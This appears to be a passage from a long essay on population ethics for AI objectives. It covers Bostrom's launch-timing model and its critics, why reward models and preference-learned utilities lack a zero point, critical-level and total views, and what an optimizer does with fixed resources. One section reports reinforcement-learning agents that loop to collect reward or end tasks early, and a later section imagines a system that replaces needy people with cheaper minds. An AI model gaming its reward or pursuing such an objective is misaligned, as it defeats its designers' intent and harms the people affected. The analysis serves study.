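Even under the total objective, waiting millions of years isn't optimal, because the risk becomes negligible long before then if safety research keeps up its pace. Deaths from old age during the wait count for much less under this objective, since new people are born and later generations can still exist.

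In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that existing people die of old age first. He thought that if existing people had no real chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement, reducing extinction risk would be very important to the person-affecting utilitarian but would not outweigh everything else. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity, so spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

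The argument from astronomical numbers has critics too. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the belief that AI needs a different framework from housing policy, medical decisions or even war comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. Its author prefers to judge AI by the ordinary standards of policy. The total view also allows replacement. If a system killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy digital minds, total welfare might be as high as if humans had survived.

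### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being, not their preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, but Bostrom's model doesn't count that preference. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks an AI launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still find an analysis of the tradeoffs useful.

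An intent-aligned system that served everyone alive would take their wishes about future people into account, but readers of the paper disagreed about how strong those wishes are. One argued that practically any politician would see worldwide infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died. Another pointed to falling birth rates and argued that people care much more about their own lives and their living relatives.

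Even modest concern for later generations would delay the launch considerably. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. This is plausible for relatives who are already alive. But people also care about children they hope to have, who can't die of old age during a delay. An early launch could prevent those children from ever existing, and concern for grandparents doesn't offset this in the same way. In reply to readers, Bostrom said that people's wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, focused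 on minimizing existential risk.

Another objection concerns a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore gets the same score as the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live equally long. One commenter argued that almost everyone would find it horrific to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet for someone who cares even slightly about later generations, the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse, because a surviving 3% could have descendants.

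Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only where launching stops raising life expectancy and doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. Some egalitarians also object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both are reasons to treat a shared risk differently from the certain death of some people, but an objective that maximizes expected years of life includes neither. The commenter answered that the problem also affects the timing models. They score a launch with a 19% risk of killing all 100 settlers the same as one that is certain to kill 19 of them.

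Bostrom's broader defence is that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He told readers that its implications are worth working out because it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" in which several ethical theories share influence. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for future work that might never get done. Häggström anticipates this defence and argues that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone, because policymakers might act on the result. Bostrom's paper states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, though he accepts that people may quote it as if it did.

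A designer who treats the calculation as one component still has to decide how to combine it with the others. If the designer simply added existing people's years of life to the total welfare of everyone who might ever live, the total welfare would dominate the sum, as it did in Alice, Bob and Charlie's compromise. A parliament could limit this by giving each theory a fixed share of the votes, but the designer would then have to choose the shares.

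## The missing zero point in utilities learned from preferences

Any objective that adds utilities across populations of different sizes needs a zero point, the utility level at which adding a life makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The usual methods for inferring utilities from people's choices measure only how far apart a person's options are on her scale, so whoever builds the scale decides where to put zero.

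### What choices leave open

Suppose a person is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin flip between coffee and water. Utilities of 0 for water, 0.5 for tea and 1 for coffee fit her choices, but so do 20, 25 and 30, because tea is still halfway between water and coffee. In general, if a utility function u fits someone's choices between gambles, then so does a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. Multiplying by a changes the unit, and adding b moves the zero point.

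Economists use this freedom to simplify their formulas. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) set everyone's utility from one of the available policies to zero. This is harmless in their model because the same people exist under every policy. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* noticed that Harsanyi's own version of his theorem includes the condition that the zero point of the social welfare function "is appropriately chosen".

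The convention is not harmless for someone who exists under only some of the options. If a designer sets everyone's utility from plan 1 to zero, this is uncontroversial for the settlers, who exist in all four plans. But the newcomers don't exist in plan 1, so setting their utility there to zero amounts to a claim about how their lives compare with never being born.

### A constant that decides the population

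Suppose a programmer adds b to the utility of everyone who exists. The sum for n people rises by b × n, which doesn't affect the ranking of options if n is the same under all of them. But if one option has more people than another, the gap between their sums changes by b for each additional person, so a large enough b can reverse the ranking.

The table shows how the four settlement plans score when the designer sets the zero at different points on the original welfare scale. Each score is the plan's total welfare minus the product of the zero level and the number of people.

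| Zero placed at | Plan 1 (100 people) | Plan 2 (200) | Plan 3 (1,000) | Plan 4 (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,300 | 6,350 | **100,400** |
| 3 | 700 | 1,700 | **3,350** | −199,600 |
| 8 | 200 | **700** | −1,650 | −699,600 |
| 14 | **−400** | −500 | −7,650 | −1,299,600 |

Plan 4 has the highest sum when the zero is below 0.95, plan 3 when it is between 0.95 and about 5.06, plan 2 when it is between about 5.06 and 13, and plan 1 when it is above 13. Each person's preferences are the same in every row. If these numbers were utilities inferred from choices, all four rows would fit the same choices equally well.

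This is the critical-level view's formula, with the zero as the critical level. People who hold that view choose the level for moral reasons, but a zero can come from a software default. If the zero is at −2, lives slightly worse than nothing count in favor of an outcome, so a million people at −1 would add a million points. Setting the zero too high is at least as serious a mistake. An outcome with no people scores 0 wherever the zero is, so it beats all four plans once the zero is above 11.5.

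Only the newcomers' zeros affect how the plans rank, and nobody can observe the newcomers' choices yet. The settlers exist in every plan, so adding a constant to a settler's utility raises all four sums equally.

Ranking plans by average utility avoids part of the problem, because adding b to everyone's utility raises every average by b and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a designer who switches to averages for this reason adopts the average view, with all its implications, to avoid a measurement problem. The switch also helps only if the unknown constant is the same for everyone. If each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero, the choice of zeros can still change the ranking when some people exist in only some plans.

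### Reward models

The comparisons that developers use to fit reward models, such as those for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), don't supply a zero either. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output x to output y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

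If x scores 3 and y scores 1, the probability that x is preferred to y is about 88%, and it is the same if they score 103 and 101. The training data therefore provide no information about a constant added to every score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt.

The missing zero point does no harm in a chatbot, which only has to choose among possible answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general test, under which such ambiguity is acceptable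 if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

Whether a system that affects population size passes this test depends on what the scores describe. If annotators compare whole plans, including plans with different numbers of people, adding a constant to every plan's score doesn't change the ranking, which is determined by the annotators' views. The constant does matter if annotators compare individual lives, the reward model learns a score for each kind of life, and the system adds up the scores of everyone a plan would create. The constant is then added once per person, so of two reward models that predict the annotators' choices equally well, one could lead to a village of 100 and the other to a city of 100,000.

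Scoring whole plans doesn't help either if annotators never compare plans with different population sizes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem in pipelines where an AI system labels the easy comparisons and people label the hard ones. The data can split into separate clusters. The reward model learns the ranking within each cluster, but the data barely constrain how far one cluster's scores lie above or below another's. If each cluster held plans for a single population size, the model could correctly rank plans of the same size and still be unreliable about which size is better.

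Developers often set the zero point at the average score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean among its remedies for reward-model problems, and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that rescaling rewards to mean zero and unit variance makes training more stable. Outside AI, *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026), which ranks Indian states, notes that a common choice is to make all the scores sum to zero. A positive score then means only that a state does better than average.

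If the zero for lives is set at the average, it depends on what is averaged. Suppose a reward model has learned the settlement's welfare scale perfectly, except for the constant. The mean over all the individual lives in the four plans is about 1.09, and setting the zero there selects plan 3. The mean of the four plans' averages is about 7.2, and setting the zero there selects plan 2. An engineer could choose either method without thinking about population.

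### An analogy: agents that prolong or end their tasks

The same arithmetic causes a documented problem in reinforcement learning, where the length of a task varies instead of the number of people. An agent collects a reward at each step, and the task may end after few steps or many. Adding a positive constant to every step's reward makes long runs more attractive, and adding a negative one makes them less attractive. If no run ever ends, the constant makes no difference, just as it makes none in a fixed population. But *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) notes that shifting the reward changes the best policy when tasks do end.

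Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this bias in methods that learn rewards by imitating an expert. These methods implicitly gave the state after the end of the task a reward of zero. One common reward formula could never be negative, so agents had an incentive to move in loops and keep collecting rewards instead of finishing the task. Agents had an incentive to finish early and avoid further penalties under another formula, which could never be positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) called these tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

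Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first with a task in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second route loops back from state 2 to state 1 once before continuing through state 2 to the goal. The learned reward is about 0.3 for moving from state 1 to state 2, about 0.48 for reaching the goal and close to zero for moving back. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so an agent that maximizes reward takes the loop. Subtracting 0.15 from every step would make the expert's route earn more than the loop, without changing how the steps compare with one another.

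They solved this by learning a reward for the state after the end instead of leaving it at zero by default. The counterpart for population would be to ask explicitly how an added life compares with no added life. Skalse and colleagues prove a result that supports this approach. A constant added to every run's total can't be inferred from people's choices between complete runs, but the zero point can be inferred if they also compare fragments of different lengths, including an empty one, because a step with zero reward is exactly as good as no step. The proof assumes unlimited data, and recovering the exact size of the other rewards also requires that people's mistakes follow a particular pattern.

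### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

The scaling that stopped Tara from dominating the settlers' sum also sets the zero point at each person's worst possible outcome. But a commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* conceded that there is no objective way to define an unbiased scale.

If the people on the list can vary, this scaling means that no added life can count as bad, because no score is below 0. Suppose possible lives run from −20 to 20, and the designer rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The 100 settlers at welfare 10 then score 0.75 each, or 75 in total. Adding 1,000 people in torment at −10, who score 0.25 each, would raise the total to 325.

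The designer could instead scale utilities using only the range of lives in the four plans. The worst life is at 1 and the best at 14, which puts the zero point at 1 and gives plan 3 the highest sum. But if somebody proposes a fifth plan in which 100 people live at 0, the zero point moves from 1 to 0 and plan 4 has the highest sum, although the new plan is worse than all the others. Scaling each person separately over the lives available to her doesn't work either, because most of plan 4's newcomers exist in no other plan. Their best and worst lives are the same, so they have no range to rescale.

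### What people would have without the AI system

A designer could instead set the zero point of each person's utility at what she would have without the AI system. The paperclips and staples case used such a rule, which required the system to leave both agents at least as well off as a fight would. One reader objected that the rule would protect a kidnapper, since he would be worse off if the system freed his captive. Another worried that it would tie the system's behavior too closely to the status quo.

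Suppose plan 1 is what would happen without the system. The newcomers then have no baseline, because they would not exist. If the system is not allowed to make any settler worse off, it must choose plan 1, because the settlers fall below 10 in the other three plans. If the designer instead uses the settlers' baseline of 10 as everyone's zero, a newcomer counts in favor of a plan only if she would live better than the settlers do now, and plan 2 has the highest score. If the settlers had started at 4, the same rule would have set the zero at 4 and selected plan 3. The rule therefore sets a higher standard for new lives in a rich society than in a poor one.

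### Being dead as the zero

Health economists measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state as bad as being dead as 0, and a year in a state worse than death as less than 0. For example, if a patient is indifferent between 10 years with an illness and 7 years in full health, a year with the illness counts as 0.7. This scale has a real zero because it is defined by comparing living in some condition with not living.

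However, that question is about ending a life, not starting one. Someone might want to go on living for the sake of her children or her unfinished work and still think that a life like hers wouldn't be worth creating. She would then be setting the zero point for starting a life higher than the zero point for continuing one.

The scale also leaves open whose years to count. Suppose a health service's software compares an operation that gives a patient 30 more healthy years with a fertility treatment that leads to the birth of a child who lives 80 healthy years. If the software counts the child's years, the fertility treatment scores 80 QALYs and the operation scores 30. If it counts only existing patients' years, the fertility treatment scores zero, leaving aside any benefit to the parents' health.

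Economists also infer a value of survival from wages. If workers accept an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for another $1,000 a year, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Finding the zero point from this figure also requires a formula for the utility of consumption. Suppose a year at consumption c has utility ln(c/c₀), so c₀ is the level at which a year of life is worth nothing. An extra dollar then adds utility of about 1/c, so a year of life is worth c × ln(c/c₀) dollars.

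For a worker who consumes $50,000 a year and has 40 years left, $10 million works out to $250,000 a year. This makes ln(c/c₀) equal to 5, so the zero is at about $340 a year. If the same worker required only $400 for the extra risk, a year would be worth $100,000 and the zero would be at about $6,800. Adding a large population that lives on $1,000 a year would count as an improvement with the first zero and as a loss with the second. Both figures extend a curve from fairly well-off workers to extreme poverty, without observations of anyone who lives near the zero, and a different curve would give different answers. Climate-economy models also turn consumption into utility, so their formulas contain a zero of this kind.

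### Each person's own wish to exist

Another option is to respect each person's own judgment about whether her life is worth having, by setting zero at the level where she is indifferent between existing and not existing. This level can differ from person to person. P-efficiency, which gives every possible person a utility for never being born, can set the zero this way.

In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, the economist Norihito Sakamoto objects that this rule favors people who are content with very poor lives. Suppose one possible settler would want to exist at any welfare above 0.5, and another only above 13. Creating the first at welfare 1 adds 0.5 to the sum, and creating the second at welfare 12 subtracts 1. Sakamoto points out that repeated changes that the rule counts as improvements can replace rich people who wish not to exist with poor people who barely wish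 to exist. A system that designs new minds could go further and give them a strong wish to exist whatever their lives are like.

The rule also requires a guess about the preferences of people who don't exist yet. Sakamoto argues that assigning probabilities to their possible preferences and using the expected value amounts to setting one objective value for everybody, since every potential person then gets the same preferences. He adds that a test based on people's own wishes does little to determine how many people there should be, because a population of any size can pass as long as everyone in it wants to exist.

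Asking people alive now wouldn't produce a single answer either. Sakamoto argues that there is serious disagreement about the standard of living at which a life is worth living. He cites lawsuits over wrongful birth and wrongful life, standards for euthanasia, and self-help groups of disabled people who regard their own lives as precious.

### A zero set by the planner

A planner can also set the zero directly, by judging when an added life improves the outcome. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics: A Position-Based Axiomatic Approach*, show how a consistent set of such judgments determines it. They describe a population by the number of people in each position, where a position might be an income, a state of health or a whole life course. The planner's ranking of populations must meet three conditions:

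1. The ranking is complete and consistent. The planner can compare any two populations, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
2. Adding the same group of people to two populations doesn't change which is better.
3. If one group is better than another, then enough copies of the better group can outweigh any other difference.

These conditions hold exactly when each position p has a number u(p) and the planner ranks populations by the sum of these numbers over everyone in them. The ranking fixes the zero of u but not its unit. u(p) is positive if adding one person at position p makes a population better, and zero if it makes no difference. Adding a constant to every u(p) would change which additions count as better or neutral, so the shifted numbers would no longer fit the planner's ranking.

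A planner who accepts these conditions and the welfare scale could choose among the four plans by deciding at what welfare level adding someone makes no difference. The planner would choose plan 3 if that level is 3, and plan 2 if it is 6.

Rusonik and Gilboa don't necessarily regard their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and each condition is open to challenge. The average view violates the second condition. It ranks one person at 10 above two people at 9, but adding ten people at 0 to both populations reverses the ranking, because the averages become about 0.9 and 1.5. The third condition has uncomfortable results when the stakes differ greatly. If an income of $1,100 a month is better than one of $1,000, then enough people receiving the extra $100 can outweigh a death. Rusonik and Gilboa suggest that the condition is easier to accept when comparisons exclude such extreme outcomes.

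The planner's zero also has the problems of any fixed critical level. A low level permits crowded outcomes, and Sakamoto describes a problem with a high one. If the zero is at 13, a million people at 12.9 score −100,000, which is worse than one person at 13, who scores 0.

Some reward models are already trained with an extra question of this kind. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out that ordinary comparisons can teach a model which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable, so it adds an option for cases where neither answer is good enough. Annotators who compare lives could likewise say whether adding a particular life would be better than adding nobody. Their answers would supply a zero point, but that zero would be the annotators' moral judgment about other people's lives.

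### Whether existence can be compared with non-existence

Several of these methods compare existing with never existing, and some philosophers reject that comparison. If a woman had never existed, she would have had no welfare, not even a welfare of zero, so it is hard to see how existing could be better or worse for her. Rusonik and Gilboa connect this problem with an older dispute about language. A statement about the rights of people who don't exist is false on Bertrand Russell's account and neither true nor false on P. F. Strawson's. Both accounts make it hard to treat a person's preference for existing over never existing as a fact about her that a designer could discover.

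A social zero doesn't need this comparison. The planner compares the settlement with and without one more person at welfare 3. Both outcomes contain people, and the planner can rank the larger settlement higher without claiming that existence is better for the added person. Rusonik and Gilboa describe the zero as the level at which the planner believes individuals would be indifferent between existing and not existing, but their mathematics uses only the planner's ranking of populations.

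A designer who accepts the objection could instead leave the comparison open for each person and rely on everyone else's preferences. Sakamoto shows that this can produce a circular ranking, as with Ada, Ben and Cleo, even if the ranking requires the support of all but one person. The table gives his construction for three people.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
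| 2 | 4 | 2 | not born |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | not born | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | not born | 4 | 2 |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for persons 1 and 2, and person 3 can't compare them. Each outcome likewise beats the next with two people in favor and nobody opposed, and outcome 6 beats outcome 1, which completes a circle. Such a circle can be constructed for any number of people above one. To avoid it, a ranking must sometimes let one person's non-existence block a change that everybody else prefers.

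Rusonik and Gilboa defend complete rankings because politicians will make decisions that affect future populations with or without a theory. Using a single zero for everyone removes the circle. If that zero is below 3, the sum ranks the outcomes with three people highest, and if it is above 3, the sum ranks the outcomes with two people highest.

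## From maximizing expected welfare to the total view

Neither choosing a zero point nor instructing an AI system to maximize expected welfare by itself commits a designer to the total view. The system calculates expected welfare by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so it still needs a rule for scoring outcomes.

Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, compare a population of 10 billion with an equal chance of 5 billion or 15 billion, with everyone at the same welfare level in every case. The total view ranks the two options as equally good because the expected number of people is the same, and an average objective does so because average welfare never changes. Both objectives maximize an expected value, but the total view ranks 15 billion happy people above 5 billion, while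 the average objective ranks them equally.

Three further assumptions lead to the total view, and a different objective can enter at each of them.

| Assumption | What can enter if a designer rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1. For a fixed group, the system ranks gambles by the expected sum of welfare | A bounded function of the total, or extra weight for the worse off |
| 2. People whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking | An average |
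| 3. The zero is at a life that is neutral for the person living it | A positive critical level |

The first assumption is the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights. It allows every score of the form g(n) × w̄ + h(n), because all such scores rank populations of the same size as total welfare does. The second assumption requires a point of welfare to count equally in populations of any size, and each added person to change the score by her own welfare minus a constant, c. That leaves only the critical-level formula, n × (w̄ − c), and the third assumption sets c to zero.

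### Ignoring people whom the choice doesn't affect

The second assumption is Rusonik and Gilboa's condition about adding the same group to two populations. Philosophers such as Tarsney and Thomas call this condition separability.

Suppose 1,000 people live at welfare 3 on a distant island, and none of the four settlement plans affects them. Including them adds 3,000 to every plan's total, so plan 4 is still best on the total view. But on the average view, the best plan changes from plan 2 to plan 3, because the overall average is now about 4.4 under plan 2 and about 4.7 under plan 3. Averaging over everyone who ever lives would likewise make the settlers' choice depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

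*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that the welfare of the dead be irrelevant. Together with the paper's other assumptions, this condition leads to critical-level rules, including versions that give priority to the worse off.

Separability is not enough on its own because, as Spears and Zuber point out, a rule that multiplies people's scores instead of adding them also ignores people who are sure to exist either way. If each life scores 2, such a rule assigns 4 to a certain population of two and an expected 5 to a coin flip between one person and three, so it favors gambling with population size. The first assumption rules this out. Spears and Zuber show that, given some basic conditions, requiring neutrality in cases like the one with 10 billion people also rules it out.

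People who care about equality have a reason to reject separability, since whether a newcomer increases inequality depends on how well off everyone else is. In one of Spears and Zuber's examples, an egalitarian rule reverses its ranking of two gambles when a person whose welfare is the same whatever happens is added to both.

### Extending Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem starts from how good each gamble is for each person, but it is hard to say how good a gamble is for someone who might never exist. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, regard such judgments as meaningless unless the person is alive in every possible outcome. They therefore apply the conditions about individual interests only to gambles in which nobody's existence is uncertain. Further conditions ensure that every other gamble is exactly as good as one of these.

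*Uncertainty and critical-level population principles* (1998) characterizes critical-level rules for gambles in which each possible person counts in proportion to her chance of existing. With a critical level of 2, a person who has a 50% chance of existing at welfare 8 adds 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3.

Thomas reaches similar rules from three principles:

1. If two options give the same chances to each pattern of welfare, they are equally good, whoever has which life.
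2. If every person faces the same chances under two options, the options are equally good.
3. If everyone is certain to share the same fate, one option is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good for each person.

The best plan is therefore the one that would be best for someone with an equal chance of being any of the possible people. This is a version of the "veil of ignorance", which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. To apply it, one must decide how to value a chance of not existing. The table shows the results if the four settlement plans involve 100,000 possible people.

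| Value of non-existence | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.064 | **1.004** |
| 2 | 2.008 | 2.019 | **2.044** | 1.004 |
| Left out of the calculation | 10 | **11.5** | 6.35 | 1.004 |

The rows correspond to the total, critical-level and average views. To support the average view, Thomas describes a frozen embryo that would develop into a child with a happy life. The parents can incubate it for certain or flip a coin to decide whether to incubate it. He and many others intuitively judge the coin flip to be no worse for the child, which suggests leaving out the outcomes in which the child doesn't exist. But he considers the resulting average view unacceptable. If existence and non-existence can't be compared at all, the principles can compare two options only when they have the same expected population size.

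The philosopher John Broome uses separability to extend Harsanyi's result from a fixed population to a changing one. He avoids comparing existence with non-existence for the person concerned, and also arrives at a critical-level view.

### What critics reject

Several objections concern the first assumption and apply even when the population is fixed. Suppose one of two settlers will have a life at welfare 10 and the other a life at welfare 5. The economist Peter Diamond suggested that tossing a coin for the better life can be fairer than assigning it, but Thomas's first principle ranks the two procedures as equally good. Thomas replies that if the toss really made things better, it would still be worth doing even if it slightly lowered the welfare of both lives. The result would then certainly be worse than under the assignment, apart from who gets which life.

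Now suppose each settler has an even chance of 10 or 0. In the first gamble, both get the same result, and in the second, one gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each settler's chances are the same either way, so the second principle ranks the two gambles equally, but only the first gamble guarantees equality. Thomas similarly replies that if equality made the first gamble better, it could remain better after a small loss that made it worse for both settlers.

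Critics also question whether society should take the same attitude to risk as individuals. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that Harsanyi's condition forbids anyone acting for society to be more cautious than people are about their own affairs, although many would expect more caution on society's behalf. Thomas suggests that this expectation may arise because people are free to make poor choices for themselves but not for others.

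*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's theorem to varying populations without assuming expected utility theory, so rejecting that theory isn't enough to avoid adding up people's welfare.

### Respecting people's attitudes to risk

A designer might want the system to take the risks that people would take for themselves, instead of imposing one attitude to risk on everyone. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known rule both does this for a fixed population and gives acceptable results when the population varies.

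He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, in which a cautious person gives a possible gain less weight than its probability. Suppose two settlers square the probability of a gain, so an even chance of gaining 10 is worth only 2.5 to each. They can take 5 each for certain or flip a coin that gives one settler 10 and the other 0. Both prefer the certain 5. But a system that applies their caution to total welfare ranks the two options equally, because the total is 10 whatever happens. To respect their preference, the system must calculate what each option is worth to each settler before adding, which gives 10 for the certain option and 5 for the coin flip.

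This method breaks down when somebody might not exist, because her welfare is undefined in outcomes where she doesn't exist. The system could consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out almost everyone in the distant future. It could also treat non-existence as welfare 0, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare.

He also tests a more elaborate rule. It first values each possible population by what its members' prospects are worth to them, then applies the same caution to uncertainty about which population will exist. In his example, three states of the world are equally likely, and everyone squares probabilities as the settlers do.

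| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | not born | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | not born, or 1 |

If Csaba isn't born in state 3, each state has a different population, and the rule gives a score of about 6.67. If Csaba is born there at welfare 1, states 2 and 3 have the same population. The rule then treats Afryea and Beom-seok as each facing an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth only 2.5 to either of them, and the score falls to about 4.56. Adding a life worth living therefore lowers the option's score, even though nobody else's welfare changes in any state.

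The dispute affects whether total utilitarians should favor voluntary human extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that they may have to if people must be very cautious on behalf of others, because humanity's future could be terrible. Mogensen objects that Pettigrew applies caution to total welfare, and that doing so can override a preference shared by everyone affected. Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk attitude has to be justifiable to the people affected, not every decision that follows from it.

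Mogensen hasn't proved that a satisfactory rule is impossible. But a designer who needs a working formula has a practical reason to use expected total welfare, which is well defined even when nobody knows who will exist. A system that uses it, however, ignores any caution people have about their own welfare.

### What an optimizer does with fixed resources

In *Optimum population size*, Greaves describes choosing a population size as an optimization problem, in which the axiology supplies the objective and the real world supplies the constraints. Suppose an AI system has resources worth R a year to share equally among n people. Each person consumes c = R/n and has utility ln(c/c₀), where c₀ is the consumption at which life is worth nothing. The total is

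V = n × ln(R / (n × c₀)).

An extra person adds her own utility, ln(c/c₀), to the total. But she also reduces everyone else's share by a fraction of about 1/n, which lowers the utility of each of the n others by about 1/n and their combined utility by about 1. Adding people therefore raises the total until ln(c/c₀) falls to 1, at c = e × c₀. Everyone then consumes about 2.7 times the zero level, and the population is R/(e × c₀).

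The optimal level of consumption doesn't depend on R. If technology makes the settlement a thousand times richer, the system creates a thousand times as many people, and nobody lives any better. Halving c₀ doubles the population and halves everyone's consumption.

A critical level of k subtracts k from each person's utility in the sum, so the system stops adding people at c = e^(1+k) × c₀. This raises the standard of living, but all further growth still goes into adding people.

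For example, suppose the 100 settlers consume $50,000 each, so R is $5 million. The two estimates of the zero based on workers' wages, $340 and $6,800, lead to very different settlements.

| Zero level of consumption | Critical level | Consumption per person | Utility per person | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $340 | 0 | about $920 | 1 | about 5,410 |
| $340 | 1 | about $2,500 | 2 | about 1,990 |
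| $340 | 2 | about $6,800 | 3 | about 730 |
| $6,800 | 0 | about $18,500 | 1 | about 270 |

The figure of 2.7 depends on utility being logarithmic. In general, the total equals R multiplied by utility per dollar, so the system chooses the consumption level that yields the most utility per dollar. That level is twice the zero level if utility is 1 − c₀/c, and four times the zero level if utility is √(c/c₀) − 1.

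People also produce resources, but accounting for this can lower the standard of living further. If utility is logarithmic and R grows in proportion to the square root of the population, an extra person lowers the others' total welfare by only 0.5. The system therefore keeps adding people until consumption per person falls to about 1.6 times the zero level.

### People with different needs

If people need different amounts to reach the zero level, a system that can choose who exists will create those who need least. A person with a zero level of $340 produces one unit of utility on about $920 a year, while someone with a zero level of $680 needs twice as much. Digital minds that could live well on very little energy would therefore displace humans, as the lamp minds did, even if the system counted only real welfare.

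People who already exist are affected too. Suppose one settler has an illness and needs $1,000 a year for her life to be worth living, while the system can create newcomers who need only $340. An extra dollar adds 1/c to the utility of anyone who consumes c, whatever her needs, so the total is highest when everyone consumes the same amount. The sick settler therefore gets about $920, and her utility is about −0.08. The total would be higher if a newcomer replaced her. More generally, anyone who needs more than about 2.7 times as much as the possible newcomer with the lowest needs ends up with negative utility.

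A designer could give extra weight to the worse off, which would direct more resources to the sick settler. But the system would still favor creating people with low needs, since they achieve more welfare with the same resources.

### Would anyone want this result?

No designer wants to turn a comfortable settlement of 100 into a poor one of 5,410, which is a good reason not to choose an objective that rewards doing so. Forbidding the system to make existing people poorer would protect the settlers. But if resources then doubled to $10 million, the best use of the extra $5 million under this objective would still be to create about 5,410 newcomers who live on $920 each.

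A defender of the total view can point out that these lives are better than barely worth living. With fixed resources, the system stops adding people while everyone is still well above the zero level, because spreading the money more thinly would produce less welfare per dollar. If living on $920 a year sounds miserable, perhaps the zero level should be higher than $340. If it were $6,800, the newcomers would live on about $18,500 a year.

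The veil of ignorance also makes the result look less repugnant. If 5,410 people could exist, keeping the settlement at 100 gives each person about a 1.8% chance of living at utility 5 and otherwise no life at all. The larger settlement gives each person a life at utility 1 for certain. For someone who treats non-existence as a neutral life, the larger settlement is clearly better. But this doesn't persuade people who leave non-existence out of the calculation, and it doesn't answer the objection that the existing settlers, who are certain to exist, would lose most of what they have.

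A more general defence is that every alternative also has a drawback, as Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?* Zuber and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper, mentioned in Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2022), that avoiding the repugnant conclusion shouldn't be the main aim of population ethics.

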